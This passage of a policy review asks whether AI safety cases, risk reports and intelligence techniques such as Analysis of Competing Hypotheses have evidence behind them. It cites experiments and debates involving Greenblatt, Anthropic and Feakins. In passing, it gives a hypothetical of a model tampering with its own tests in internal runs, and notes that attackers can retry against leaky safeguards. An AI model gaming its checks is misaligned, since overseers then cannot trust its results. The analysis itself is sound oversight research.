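Finally, supporters argue that AI should not have to meet a standard that other industries did not. No government tests safety cases by requiring them for some nuclear reactors, chosen at random, and not for others. Clymer and colleagues note that six British industries use safety cases, and they model their own framework on established engineering methods. They also reproduce a risk matrix from aviation as a way to decide which risks are acceptable. Buhl and colleagues say that evidence on whether safety cases work is scarce partly because the nature of risk makes it hard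 to produce. If lawmakers had insisted on experiments first, industries that now have good safety records might have gone without useful precautions for decades.

The comparison shows that societies often accept safety practices without a trial. It is weaker evidence that the practices work, because an industry with a good safety record usually takes many precautions at once, and the record does not show which ones helped. Critics in those industries have long complained that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance.

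Frontier AI also lacks most of the ways that established industries have to catch mistaken judgments. Clymer and colleagues mention an aviation standard that requires an aircraft's navigation system to estimate its position to within ten nautical miles, with a specified reliability. Engineers can measure that directly. Aircraft of one design may also fly for decades, so investigators can apply lessons from incidents to the same design. AI developers replace their models much faster, and a safety argument that held for one model may fail for the next. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

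## The case for standardising something else

People who want to validate protocols first and people who want to adopt them now mostly agree about which protocols matter. Some critics think developers and governments have chosen the wrong ones, and that testing them would not fix this. For example, a trial might show that reviewers judge safety cases accurately, but it would not help if a safety case's author never looked for the worst evidence.

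### Risk reports instead of safety cases

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe", and that this is bad for their thinking. He expects the effect to be worse because a company that couldn't make a good case would very likely carry on anyway, and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible. He also doubts that companies will write serious cases about the risks that concern him most.

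Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports. A risk report compiles the evidence about the catastrophic risk that a company poses now or soon will, including incidents, staff interviews and broken commitments, and lists the questions that the evidence can't settle. It need not reach a verdict. Suppose a model has tampered with its own tests twice in 10,000 internal runs. A company writing a safety case would have to explain why the system is safe enough anyway, but in a risk report it could describe both incidents and admit that nobody knows why they happened. Greenblatt thinks this is more helpful while people disagree so widely about the risks.

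Greenblatt himself raises the main objection, that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Evidence about new systems is thin, and companies can choose not to look for more. A company required to make a safety case fails if its evidence is thin, whereas readers of a risk report may take thin evidence to mean that nobody has found anything to worry about. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to stop anyone. He would still let a company include a safety case in its risk report, where outside reviewers could criticise it.

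A reader of Redwood Research's blog replied that changing the name would make little difference. The reader thought researchers who are reluctant to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would be about as reluctant in a risk report. Neither side cites an experiment, and Greenblatt concedes that strong pressure to downplay concerns could remain after the change.

The closest thing to evidence comes from Anthropic, which made a similar change in February 2026. Early that month, its policy still required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. The company had to argue that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.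 Two weeks later, the company rewrote the policy and introduced regular risk reports.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he expects it to be easier to be honest in a report that only describes the level of risk.

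Karnofsky's account, though he is defending his own reform, partly supports both Greenblatt and the reader who disagreed with him. Karnofsky did see pressure on people's judgment, but it came from what the company had committed to do if it reached an unwelcome conclusion, and Anthropic dropped that commitment when it changed the document. If its reports are now more candid, that may be due to the weaker consequences rather than the new format, which would be a problem for anyone who wants risk reports to restrain developers.

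Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months and to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. Greenblatt would ideally have an independent team inside the company write such reports, but Anthropic's own experts draft them, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy give final approval. The policy requires outside review only in some circumstances. Anthropic calls such review an experiment, though the evaluator METR has since reviewed some of its risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, found the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

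Anthropic still recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their most capable models will not lead to catastrophe. But it doesn't promise to meet that standard itself if its competitors don't.

### Doubts about the engineering analogy

Safety cases owe much of their appeal to their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubts that AI is similar enough for the comparison to help. An aircraft has a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test, and the difficulty is managing the complexity. An AI system may consist of little more than one model that nobody understands well, plus some tools. The risks that companies want to rule out also involve an adversary, which may be a person misusing the model or the model itself.

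A given failure rate is much less reassuring when there is an adversary. If a relief valve fails 1% of the time and operators need it once a year, it will fail them about once a century. But if a safeguard lets through 1% of harmful requests, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked.

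People who disagreed with Shlegeris replied that developers should have to show that their risks are acceptably low whether or not AI resembles aviation. If they can't yet, that shows how much alignment research remains. Shlegeris later accepted that he had assumed a safety analysis must treat AI systems as adversaries, which might not be true if researchers learned to build trustworthy ones. His doubt is a good reason not to cite aviation as evidence that AI safety cases will work, but a weaker reason not to ask developers to argue that their risks are acceptably low.

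Safety engineers have a different complaint, which is that AI researchers have copied too little. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI safety cases with established practice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The early proposals for AI safety cases rely on the fact that safety-critical industries use them.
2. That fact supports using them for AI only if the relevant techniques carry over.
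3. In those industries, a safety case rests on an analysis of hazards, or potential sources of harm, that continues from early design until the system is retired.
4. AI safety cases mostly argue from tests of a finished model.
5. So the record of safety cases elsewhere gives little reason to trust AI safety cases in their present form.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests, such as checking how an engine copes with hitting a bird, are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. The equivalent for AI would include decisions about training data, such as whether to remove material on biological weapons. In most AI safety cases, developers instead claim that a model is safe because they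 couldn't find anything wrong with it when it was ready for release.

This is a fair description of much of the early work, but less so of recent practice. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines call for safety documentation before a large training run continues, which is well before release. The first step is also a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who gave other reasons for writing safety cases, such as exposing hidden assumptions. The second is a matter of degree, since AI researchers have borrowed some techniques, including ways of diagramming an argument. But the conclusion could be stronger in one respect. Buhl and colleagues admitted that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases in any industry, so even AI researchers who copied them faithfully would be adopting a trusted but little-tested practice.

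Feakins and colleagues also answer Greenblatt. They think his complaint is really about "paper safety", the long-standing name for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. In their view, a proper safety case already gathers the evidence about risk that he wants. But experienced industries produce improper ones too. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British judge, reviewed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the aircraft's safety case had missed obvious risks, and he listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military system.

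His review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" more than a decade before Greenblatt's similar proposal. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They cite this against Clymer and colleagues, who wanted regulators to read a risk case alongside each safety case. But the rejection is weak evidence about whether the idea would have worked, and because of it the armed forces never found out whether the new name would have changed what people wrote.

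### Words that have changed their meaning

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the harsher charge that AI companies and AI safety organisations practise "safety revisionism", keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while discarding the standards behind it. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and are mainly concerned with military uses of AI.

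Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the safety case. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use of a technology. Analysts turn this into a threshold, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set the target for how robust its safeguards should be. If a developer both chooses the target and argues that it has met it, even a sound argument may give the public very little information.

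Red teaming has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which they then try to prevent through training or filters. Khlaaf and Myers West think this is closer to what engineers call stress testing. They add that it can't show a system is safe for a particular job, because the testers haven't specified the job. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still be dangerously bad at identifying military targets.

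The confusion matters most when someone relies on the familiar meaning. A defence official who hears that a model has a safety case may approve it on the assumption that it meets military standards. But an activity can be useful even if its name has changed meaning. An AI red team, for example, can still find real faults. Some AI safety cases also have numerical thresholds, such as the one-in-ten-million chance per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, though that figure is open to the stronger criticism that no public body chose it.

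Khlaaf and Myers West disagree with Greenblatt on one point. They say safety engineers have long had people raise defeaters against the case, to counter the danger that authors will look only for evidence in their favour. But the existence of this technique does not show whether authors or reviewers raise the right defeaters in practice.

### What the critics want instead

People who work on AI safety cases are divided about making them the standard. An informal survey from January 2026 found a wide spread of views, though only two people replied by email and the rest were published opinions. One reply came from Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 proposal for AI safety cases. He expected most of their value to come from clearer thinking. Trying to construct one had led him to consider faults too rare to show up in tests but common enough to appear in use. For now, though, he preferred risk reports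 as a basis for policy because they take less work and restrict development less.

The other respondent, who was anonymous, thought safety cases should probably be a priority, since companies want to release systems that may be unsafe and should have to explain why that is acceptable. Greenblatt expected safety cases to have only a small effect on what companies do, especially less responsible ones. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies would write honest safety cases and act on them, which depends on politics as well as the method.

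The evidence for each alternative is also incomplete. Greenblatt wants risk reports, with comments from outside experts who have no financial stake in the company. He recommends starting with pilots, and Anthropic's reports could serve as one. But publishing them doesn't show that readers estimate the risk more accurately than they would from a safety case based on the same facts. The same evidence is missing for more modest ideas, such as Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart's proposal that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Shlegeris offers no replacement template, and he thinks information security is a poor model too.

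Feakins and colleagues would keep the safety case but rebuild it around risk management. A developer would list the hazards, reduce each one as far as is reasonably practicable, and log who is responsible for what. A named person would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They oppose Clymer and colleagues' suggestion of turning safety arguments into fixed rules, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. They support the diagrams they recommend by citing a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in that notation. Like the spread of SATs among intelligence agencies, this is evidence that the diagrams were adopted, not that they helped anyone spot a dangerous aircraft.

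Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives, courts and civil society to agree on how much risk is tolerable, and accept that this could take years or decades. Assessors would then use established military and engineering tests to check whether a system is fit for a specific use. No experiment could validate the risk threshold, because how many deaths a society will accept is a political choice. An experiment could show whether assessors correctly identify the systems that meet the threshold, but Khlaaf and Myers West argue mainly from precedents in nuclear power and defence.

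Their example of a proper threshold is the safety integrity level, which engineers use to specify how often a protective system may fail. A level 2 system may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed. Feakins and colleagues would also like AI standards of this kind, though they acknowledge that engineers have had reservations about the levels for years. An engineer can estimate a relief valve's failure rate by testing it repeatedly under realistic conditions, but the failure rate of a safeguard on an AI model would depend on who was attacking it and how long they kept trying.

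## Do structured techniques make analysts more accurate?

Most of the argument over AI protocols is about what people expect a protocol to do, but researchers have tested one structured analytic technique (SAT), the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in randomised experiments. The experiments are few and mostly small, and only some measured accuracy. Apart from one early, mixed result, they give no sign that ACH makes analysts more accurate, but they don't firmly establish that it does harm.

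### How ACH works

Heuer's full procedure has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that only one of them can be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis and draw a tentative conclusion.
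6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify future events that would support or undermine them.

The ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). At step 5, however, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero counts as the most likely. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, illustrate the effect with two hypotheses and five items of evidence:

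| Hypothesis | Ratings | Sum of negative ratings | Sum of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 |

A rule that ranks hypotheses only by the evidence against them can put B above A even when four items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B, because the evidence against B is slightly weaker. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence questions are mostly about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one piece of contrary evidence seldom rules out an answer.

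In probability theory, supporting evidence counts as much as opposing evidence. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and each of the four supporting items is 1.5 times as likely if A is true as if B is true. If the items are independent, together they make A about five times as likely as B (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). If the fifth item is half as likely under A as under B, it halves that ratio to about 2.5.

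The result can also depend on how readily an analyst uses the strongest rating. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more heavily against B. All of them give A a total of −5. The first rates each of the three items −2, so B gets −6 and A wins. The second gives two ratings of −2 and one of −1, which produces a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, so B gets −3 and wins. (Mandel and colleagues, who devised the example, have the first and third verdicts the wrong way round, but their point holds.)

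Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". A 2009 US government handbook also calls it highly effective for large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the handbook cites no evidence.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts who were attending a training course. They randomly assigned 25 to learn ACH before the experiment and use it on the task. The other 25 learned it afterwards and could do the task however they liked. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience.

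The analysts estimated the probability that a man captured in an invented region belonged to each of its four tribes. The Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts saw how common 12 features were in each tribe and which of those features the captive had. For example, 90% of the Conda but only 10% of the Acanda were under 40. They were told to assume that this information was true.

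The researchers calculated the correct probabilities using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They multiplied each tribe's share of the population by the probability of each of the 12 observations in that tribe, then scaled the four results to sum to 1. This assumes that the features are independent within each tribe. The resulting probabilities are 46% that the captive is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. An analyst's error was the average gap between the analyst's stated probabilities and these figures.

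| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.21 | .14 |
| Sum of the four tribes' probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 | .13 |
| Excess of the tribes' probabilities over those for "friendly" and "hostile" groups (should be 0) | 0.82 | 0.56 | .08 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | .29 | .24 | .78 |
| Correlation of analysts' ratings of each feature's usefulness with its actual usefulness | .68 | .17 | < .001 |

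The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if ACH had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below .05. Error was moderately lower among the analysts who did not use ACH (d = 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error ran from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. An experiment of this size therefore can't rule out a small benefit, no effect or considerable harm.

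The paper's wording is sometimes firmer than these results justify. It says that analysts "left to their own devices performed better" than those who used ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) later said that ACH had increased the excess in the sum of the probabilities, without mentioning that p was .13. The safer reading is that ACH did not help on this task and may have hurt.

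ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which features were useful for identifying the tribe, but this didn't help them reach a better answer. Among analysts who didn't use ACH, those who judged usefulness well tended to have lower errors (r = −.42), whereas among ACH users the two were almost unrelated (r = −.10). Mandel and colleagues did not expect this and want it replicated. They speculate that ACH makes analysts concentrate on each row of evidence and then gives them a poor rule for combining the rows.

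Both groups did badly. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe a probability of 25% would have had an error of about 0.13, well below either group's average. Random numbers between 0 and 1 gave an error of 0.33. According to the paper, the analysts' answers carried so little information about which tribe was more likely that any difference between the groups was harder to detect.

### What the analysts did with the method

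Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts from the same experiment, so their results aren't independent confirmation. Nine of the 25 analysts with ACH chose the right tribe as the most likely, as did eight of the 24 without it who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

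Only five of the 25 analysts assigned to ACH followed its rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen counted evidence on both sides, as most of the untrained analysts did. This makes the result harder to interpret as a test of the method Heuer intended. It is still relevant to an agency that makes a technique standard, because the agency will get the technique as its staff actually use it. Dhami and colleagues add that a British defence handbook uses the name ACH for a scoring method quite different from Heuer's.

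ACH also has no step for base rates, which here were the tribes' shares of the population. Three analysts with ACH used base rates, compared with 13 without it. The base rates mattered because leaving them out of the Bayesian calculation makes the rarest tribe, the Acanda, the most likely at 36%, ahead of the Conda at 33%.

Following the rule faithfully might not have helped either. Suppose an analyst rates a feature −2 against a tribe if only 10% of its members would match the captive, −1 if 25% would, and 0 if 40% or more would. All four tribes then score −7. Other ways of rating would give other results, but in practice 20 of the 25 analysts with ACH ranked at least two tribes equally, compared with three of the 16 analysts without ACH who ranked all four.

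A defender of ACH could fairly call this a hard test. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that ACH will depart from Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses start out far from equally likely, as they did here. The task also supplied all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of more, which is much of what Heuer hoped for. The benchmark was a calculation, whereas working analysts learn from events whether they were right, if they learn at all.

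The researchers reply that real problems are murkier, with unreliable sources and unclear hypotheses, and that they see no reason why ACH should help there if it fails on an easier problem. That is plausible but not conclusive, because a checklist that is of little use when all the facts fit on one page may still help analysts keep track of hundreds of reports.

Heuer's chapter recommends ACH partly because the matrix records how the analyst reached a conclusion. The written work casts some doubt on this benefit too. In nine of the 25 cases with ACH, the final conclusion didn't match the analyst's own revised matrix, so a supervisor who relied on the matrix to understand the conclusion would have been misled. In the group without ACH, the conclusion matched the earlier working in all 16 cases that the researchers could check. However, 15 analysts with ACH checked how sensitive their conclusions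 were to their assumptions, and only one without it did.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried improving the probabilities after the analysts had finished. They first replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that summed to 1. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 1.2, so each is reduced by 0.05. This cut the average error across both groups by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped the ACH group more, and afterwards the two groups' errors were almost the same. Most of the extra error with ACH had therefore come from probabilities that were too high overall.

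Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from averaging just two or three analysts' probabilities. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not improve the average.

The cut of 61% is less impressive than it sounds. Almost anything that pulls extreme answers towards the middle will do well on this task, because a flat answer of 25% has an error of about 0.13. The researchers found that averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence, because it improved steadily as the researchers averaged more analysts' answers but not when they averaged random numbers. The analysts evidently knew something about which tribes were more likely, and averaging removed some of the noise that hid it.

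Unlike ACH, these corrections take a few seconds, need no training and leave analysts free to reason as they like. But they require several people to state numerical probabilities for the same question, which many agencies avoid. An agency that keeps a record of past forecasts can also correct for a consistent bias. Mandel and a colleague had earlier found that moving Canadian strategic forecasts closer to 0 or 1 removed much of their underconfidence.

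Evidence from real forecasts is promising but disputed. Mandel and colleagues cite Stastny and Lehner's comparison of conventional intelligence reports with a classified prediction market, where analysts bet on events and could see the combined forecast. The market was substantially more accurate, but the reports seldom gave numbers, so readers had to estimate the probabilities they implied. According to a later critique, these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions, and the readers' personal forecasts, updated after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market.

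### Other experiments on ACH

The earlier experiments mostly examined confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the experiment in a journal under the same title.

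Participants assessed three explanations for a fatal explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989: that a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, that friction had caused a spark, or that the gun captain had planted a device. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds and, after each round, divided 100 points among the explanations. The researchers chose the items so that the friction explanation looked weakest at first but had the least evidence against it by the end. Twelve participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the other 12 filled one in only after giving their final verdict.

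Participants generally recognised when evidence contradicted their current view, but gave it less weight than evidence that agreed with it. ACH reduced this bias only in participants who had never worked as analysts. Dhami and colleagues say this was partly because the experienced participants were less biased to begin with. They also report that ACH did not seem to make anyone more willing to switch to another explanation. Dividing 24 people by both method and experience leaves about six in each subgroup, so a few unusual participants could have produced the difference. The experiment also couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

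Whitesmith reported in 2019 that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people receive evidence. She thinks fewer than 50 participants can be enough for a study of these biases. That is true if the effects are large, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit. In a larger experiment, 191 law students assessed a criminal suspect, and those trained in ACH did no better than the others at seeking out or valuing evidence of innocence. Both groups already sought more evidence that could clear the suspect than incriminate him, so there was little bias for ACH to correct. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the ACH matrix.

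Karvetski and Mandel wanted evidence that looked more like real intelligence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases included a background check that described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants graded for reliability on NATO's scale. Participants first said what probability each phrase and grade conveyed to them, so the researchers could compare each participant's later answers with what Bayes' theorem implied given that participant's own interpretation of the evidence.

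The six cases formed three pairs with the same structure but with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped. A consistent person would therefore also swap the two probabilities. Participants using ACH deviated from this by an average of 0.22, and the others by 0.18 (p = .051). The difference is small and of borderline significance, but it goes against the common belief that following set steps makes people more consistent.

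ACH showed no advantage on the other measures either. Both groups were far too cautious. Their own readings of the evidence implied probabilities that were on average 33 percentage points away from 50%, but the probabilities they stated were only 13 points away, after the researchers adjusted each pair to sum to 1. Participants using ACH also let evidence they considered worthless influence their ratings. A report they thought was no better than a coin toss still moved their ratings towards its claim about a third as far as a report they thought was certain.

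The cases had no true answers, so the experiment measured coherence rather than accuracy. The participants weren't analysts, and they learned ACH from a single slide and instructions along the way. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. After using it, their answers were less coherent, and averages of several people's answers were less accurate. Individually, participants were about as accurate as a control group.

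*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) examined only the layout of the matrix. The researchers gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence in one of three forms: an ACH matrix, a matrix with the rows and columns swapped, or ordinary text. Most people with the ACH matrix or the text chose the answer reached by counting only supporting evidence, while most people with the swapped matrix did not (p = .009 for the overall difference). The researchers suggest that reading along a row makes it easier to weigh the evidence for one hypothesis at a time.

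The researchers also gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, this time all in the form of an ACH matrix. Two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on opposing evidence, as ACH requires. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer as they should have, compared with a third of those who relied only on opposing evidence, though that group had just nine people. Still, if most analysts already weigh both sides, following ACH's scoring rule would mean switching to a worse method.

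### A more flexible technique

These results don't show whether analysts need less structure or just a better kind. An experiment published in 2021 and funded by the US intelligence community's research agency compared unaided reasoning with two structured techniques in a web application. One technique had a fixed sequence of steps loosely based on ACH, but it left out the matrix and allowed supporting evidence to count. The other gave people tools and prompts to use in any order. This flexible technique produced higher-quality reasoning than either the fixed sequence or unaided reasoning.

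The participants were American graduates recruited online. The researchers had designed the flexible technique themselves, although they registered their plans in advance. They scored the quality of participants' reasoning, not the accuracy of their probabilities. In a 2009 lecture to the National Academies, Heuer argued that accuracy was a poor test of ACH because circumstances change after an analyst makes a judgment, and an estimate such as 70% is hard to call right or wrong.

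Heuer's second objection is much weaker if researchers score many judgments, because they can then check calibration. Quality of reasoning is easier to assess, but an agency that adopts a technique because it makes reasoning look better is assuming that the conclusions will be better too. In the tribe experiment, much better ratings of the evidence did not lead to better conclusions.

### Why the reviews disagree

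Reviewers of this research have reached quite different conclusions. In 2017 Coulthart wrote that ACH had been "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". His dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, more cautiously called his evaluation a "modest attempt". A 2023 review of three techniques found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but none for ACH. Another review, of six experiments, concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, and advised agencies not to mandate it.

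Timing explains part of the disagreement. Coulthart wrote before the experiments on British analysts and Canadian graduates, when most of the research was on confirmation bias. Some of the earlier studies couldn't have shown much either way. In one, all nine groups of students used ACH, so there was nothing to compare it with. Another used 27 junior engineers and compared ACH with two techniques that people don't normally use for testing hypotheses.

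The reviews also use different measures of success. In the USS Iowa experiment, ACH reduced bias among inexperienced people, but there is almost no evidence that it improves accuracy. Research on brainstorming usually counts ideas, which doesn't show whether analysts reach more accurate conclusions. Even on that measure, people who work alone and then combine their lists usually come up with more ideas than the same number of people talking in a group.

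Summaries of the same experiment can also differ. Around 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes and colleagues, who modelled their own training materials on his, called the results mixed because ACH had helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. A reviewer who relied on the first summary would count the experiment as a success for ACH.

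A weakness of the sceptical reviews is that much of the recent evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Mandel took part in three of the main experiments and co-wrote the review that covers six. The findings may still be right, and Whitesmith and the researchers who tested law students reached similar conclusions independently. But a large experiment run jointly by supporters and critics of ACH, on a task both sides had agreed to beforehand, would be more persuasive than another review.

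### From ACH to other techniques

ACH is only one of dozens of SATs, and its problems come largely from particular features, such as the rule to ignore supporting evidence and the lack of a step for base rates. Many other SATs have no scoring rule at all. For example, a team that lists its assumptions before writing a paper isn't exposed to the same errors, and the experiments on ACH provide almost no evidence about whether listing assumptions helps.

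These results undermine the general defence that a structured technique can't hurt. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that concentrating on a technique's steps may reduce accuracy most among the best analysts, and might even improve it among the weakest. The USS Iowa experiment, in which ACH helped only people without experience, fits this idea but is too small to confirm it. If the idea is correct, an agency that trains everyone in the same technique could help its recruits but make its experts less accurate.

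It is unknown whether such results would carry over to people who assess AI systems, but intelligence work may be less unusual than it seems. A meta-analysis in the chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. Like an intelligence analyst, a reviewer of a safety case has to combine many uncertain items into one verdict. A form that makes the reviewer rate each item separately could improve the ratings without improving the verdict, as happened with the tribes.

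Participants in most of these experiments also worked alone, whereas agencies often use SATs in teams. Heuer thought that a shared matrix would show colleagues exactly where they disagreed and make the argument less personal. The study of nine student groups found that confirmation bias persisted with ACH and was stronger in groups whose members started with similar views. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether ACH had improved the discussions.

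## Do safety cases help people judge whether a system is safe?

Engineers have relied on safety cases for longer than intelligence analysts have used ACH, but researchers have tested safety cases even less. Most published work is about how to write, draw, review or automate a safety case, and very little compares the judgments of people who had one with those of people who didn't.

### What engineers know about their value

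Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, looked for serious research on whether the money and effort spent on a safety case do more good than they would if spent on other safety work, and found little. Reports of successful projects didn't show this, and they considered such reports little more than detailed anecdotes. They work at the University of York, whose researchers did much to develop the modern method, so they had no obvious motive to criticize it.

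The obvious alternative to safety cases is a set of detailed rules. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the British enthusiasm for safety cases to a 1970s government committee, which observed that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Some engineers still think that strict industry-specific standards would be a better use of the effort. Nobody has compared the two approaches well enough to say who is right. Habli and colleagues point out that a safety case is very likely to have some effect, because it uses money that could have paid for something else, such as another month of testing.

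The main attempt to collect the supposed benefits is a 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues, who drew on published work and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues list the seven claims that came out of it:

1. Safety cases succeed where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
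4. They organise information more effectively.
5. They meet the challenges of certifying modern systems.
6. They make certification more efficient.
7. They offer a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

Habli and colleagues think all seven claims are too coarse to study easily, but some are more promising. A researcher could test the fourth by giving engineers the same facts in two formats and asking them questions, and the second by checking how many known hazards each method covers. Companies could test the third by finding out whether staff know who is responsible for what, and the sixth by comparing costs. The first is close to untestable, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that a safety case wasn't suitable in that situation. Testing the fifth and seventh would require someone to define the challenges and the standard of diligence.

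All seven claims could be true of a method that does not help assessors judge more accurately whether a system is safe.

Habli and colleagues thought there were decent reasons, short of experiments, to expect safety cases to help. They noted that hardly any safety practice has good evidence behind it, because accidents are rare, data are confidential and no company wants to pay for the same safety work twice. But they warned that without better evidence, the people who promote safety cases risked "a crisis of legitimacy". Habli later co-wrote, with Feakins, the paper that urges AI developers to follow established practice more closely.

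### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing. She warned that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may think too little about how it could fail. She wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Greenblatt makes a similar complaint about AI companies, and Haddon-Cave found a similar problem in the safety case for the Nimrod.

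Habli and colleagues reply that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only after development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Besides raising defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), reviewers could rate both how sufficient each item of evidence is and how far it falls short. The researchers who proposed these double ratings said that early experience showed less confirmation bias, but according to Graydon and Holloway, no experiment supported that claim.

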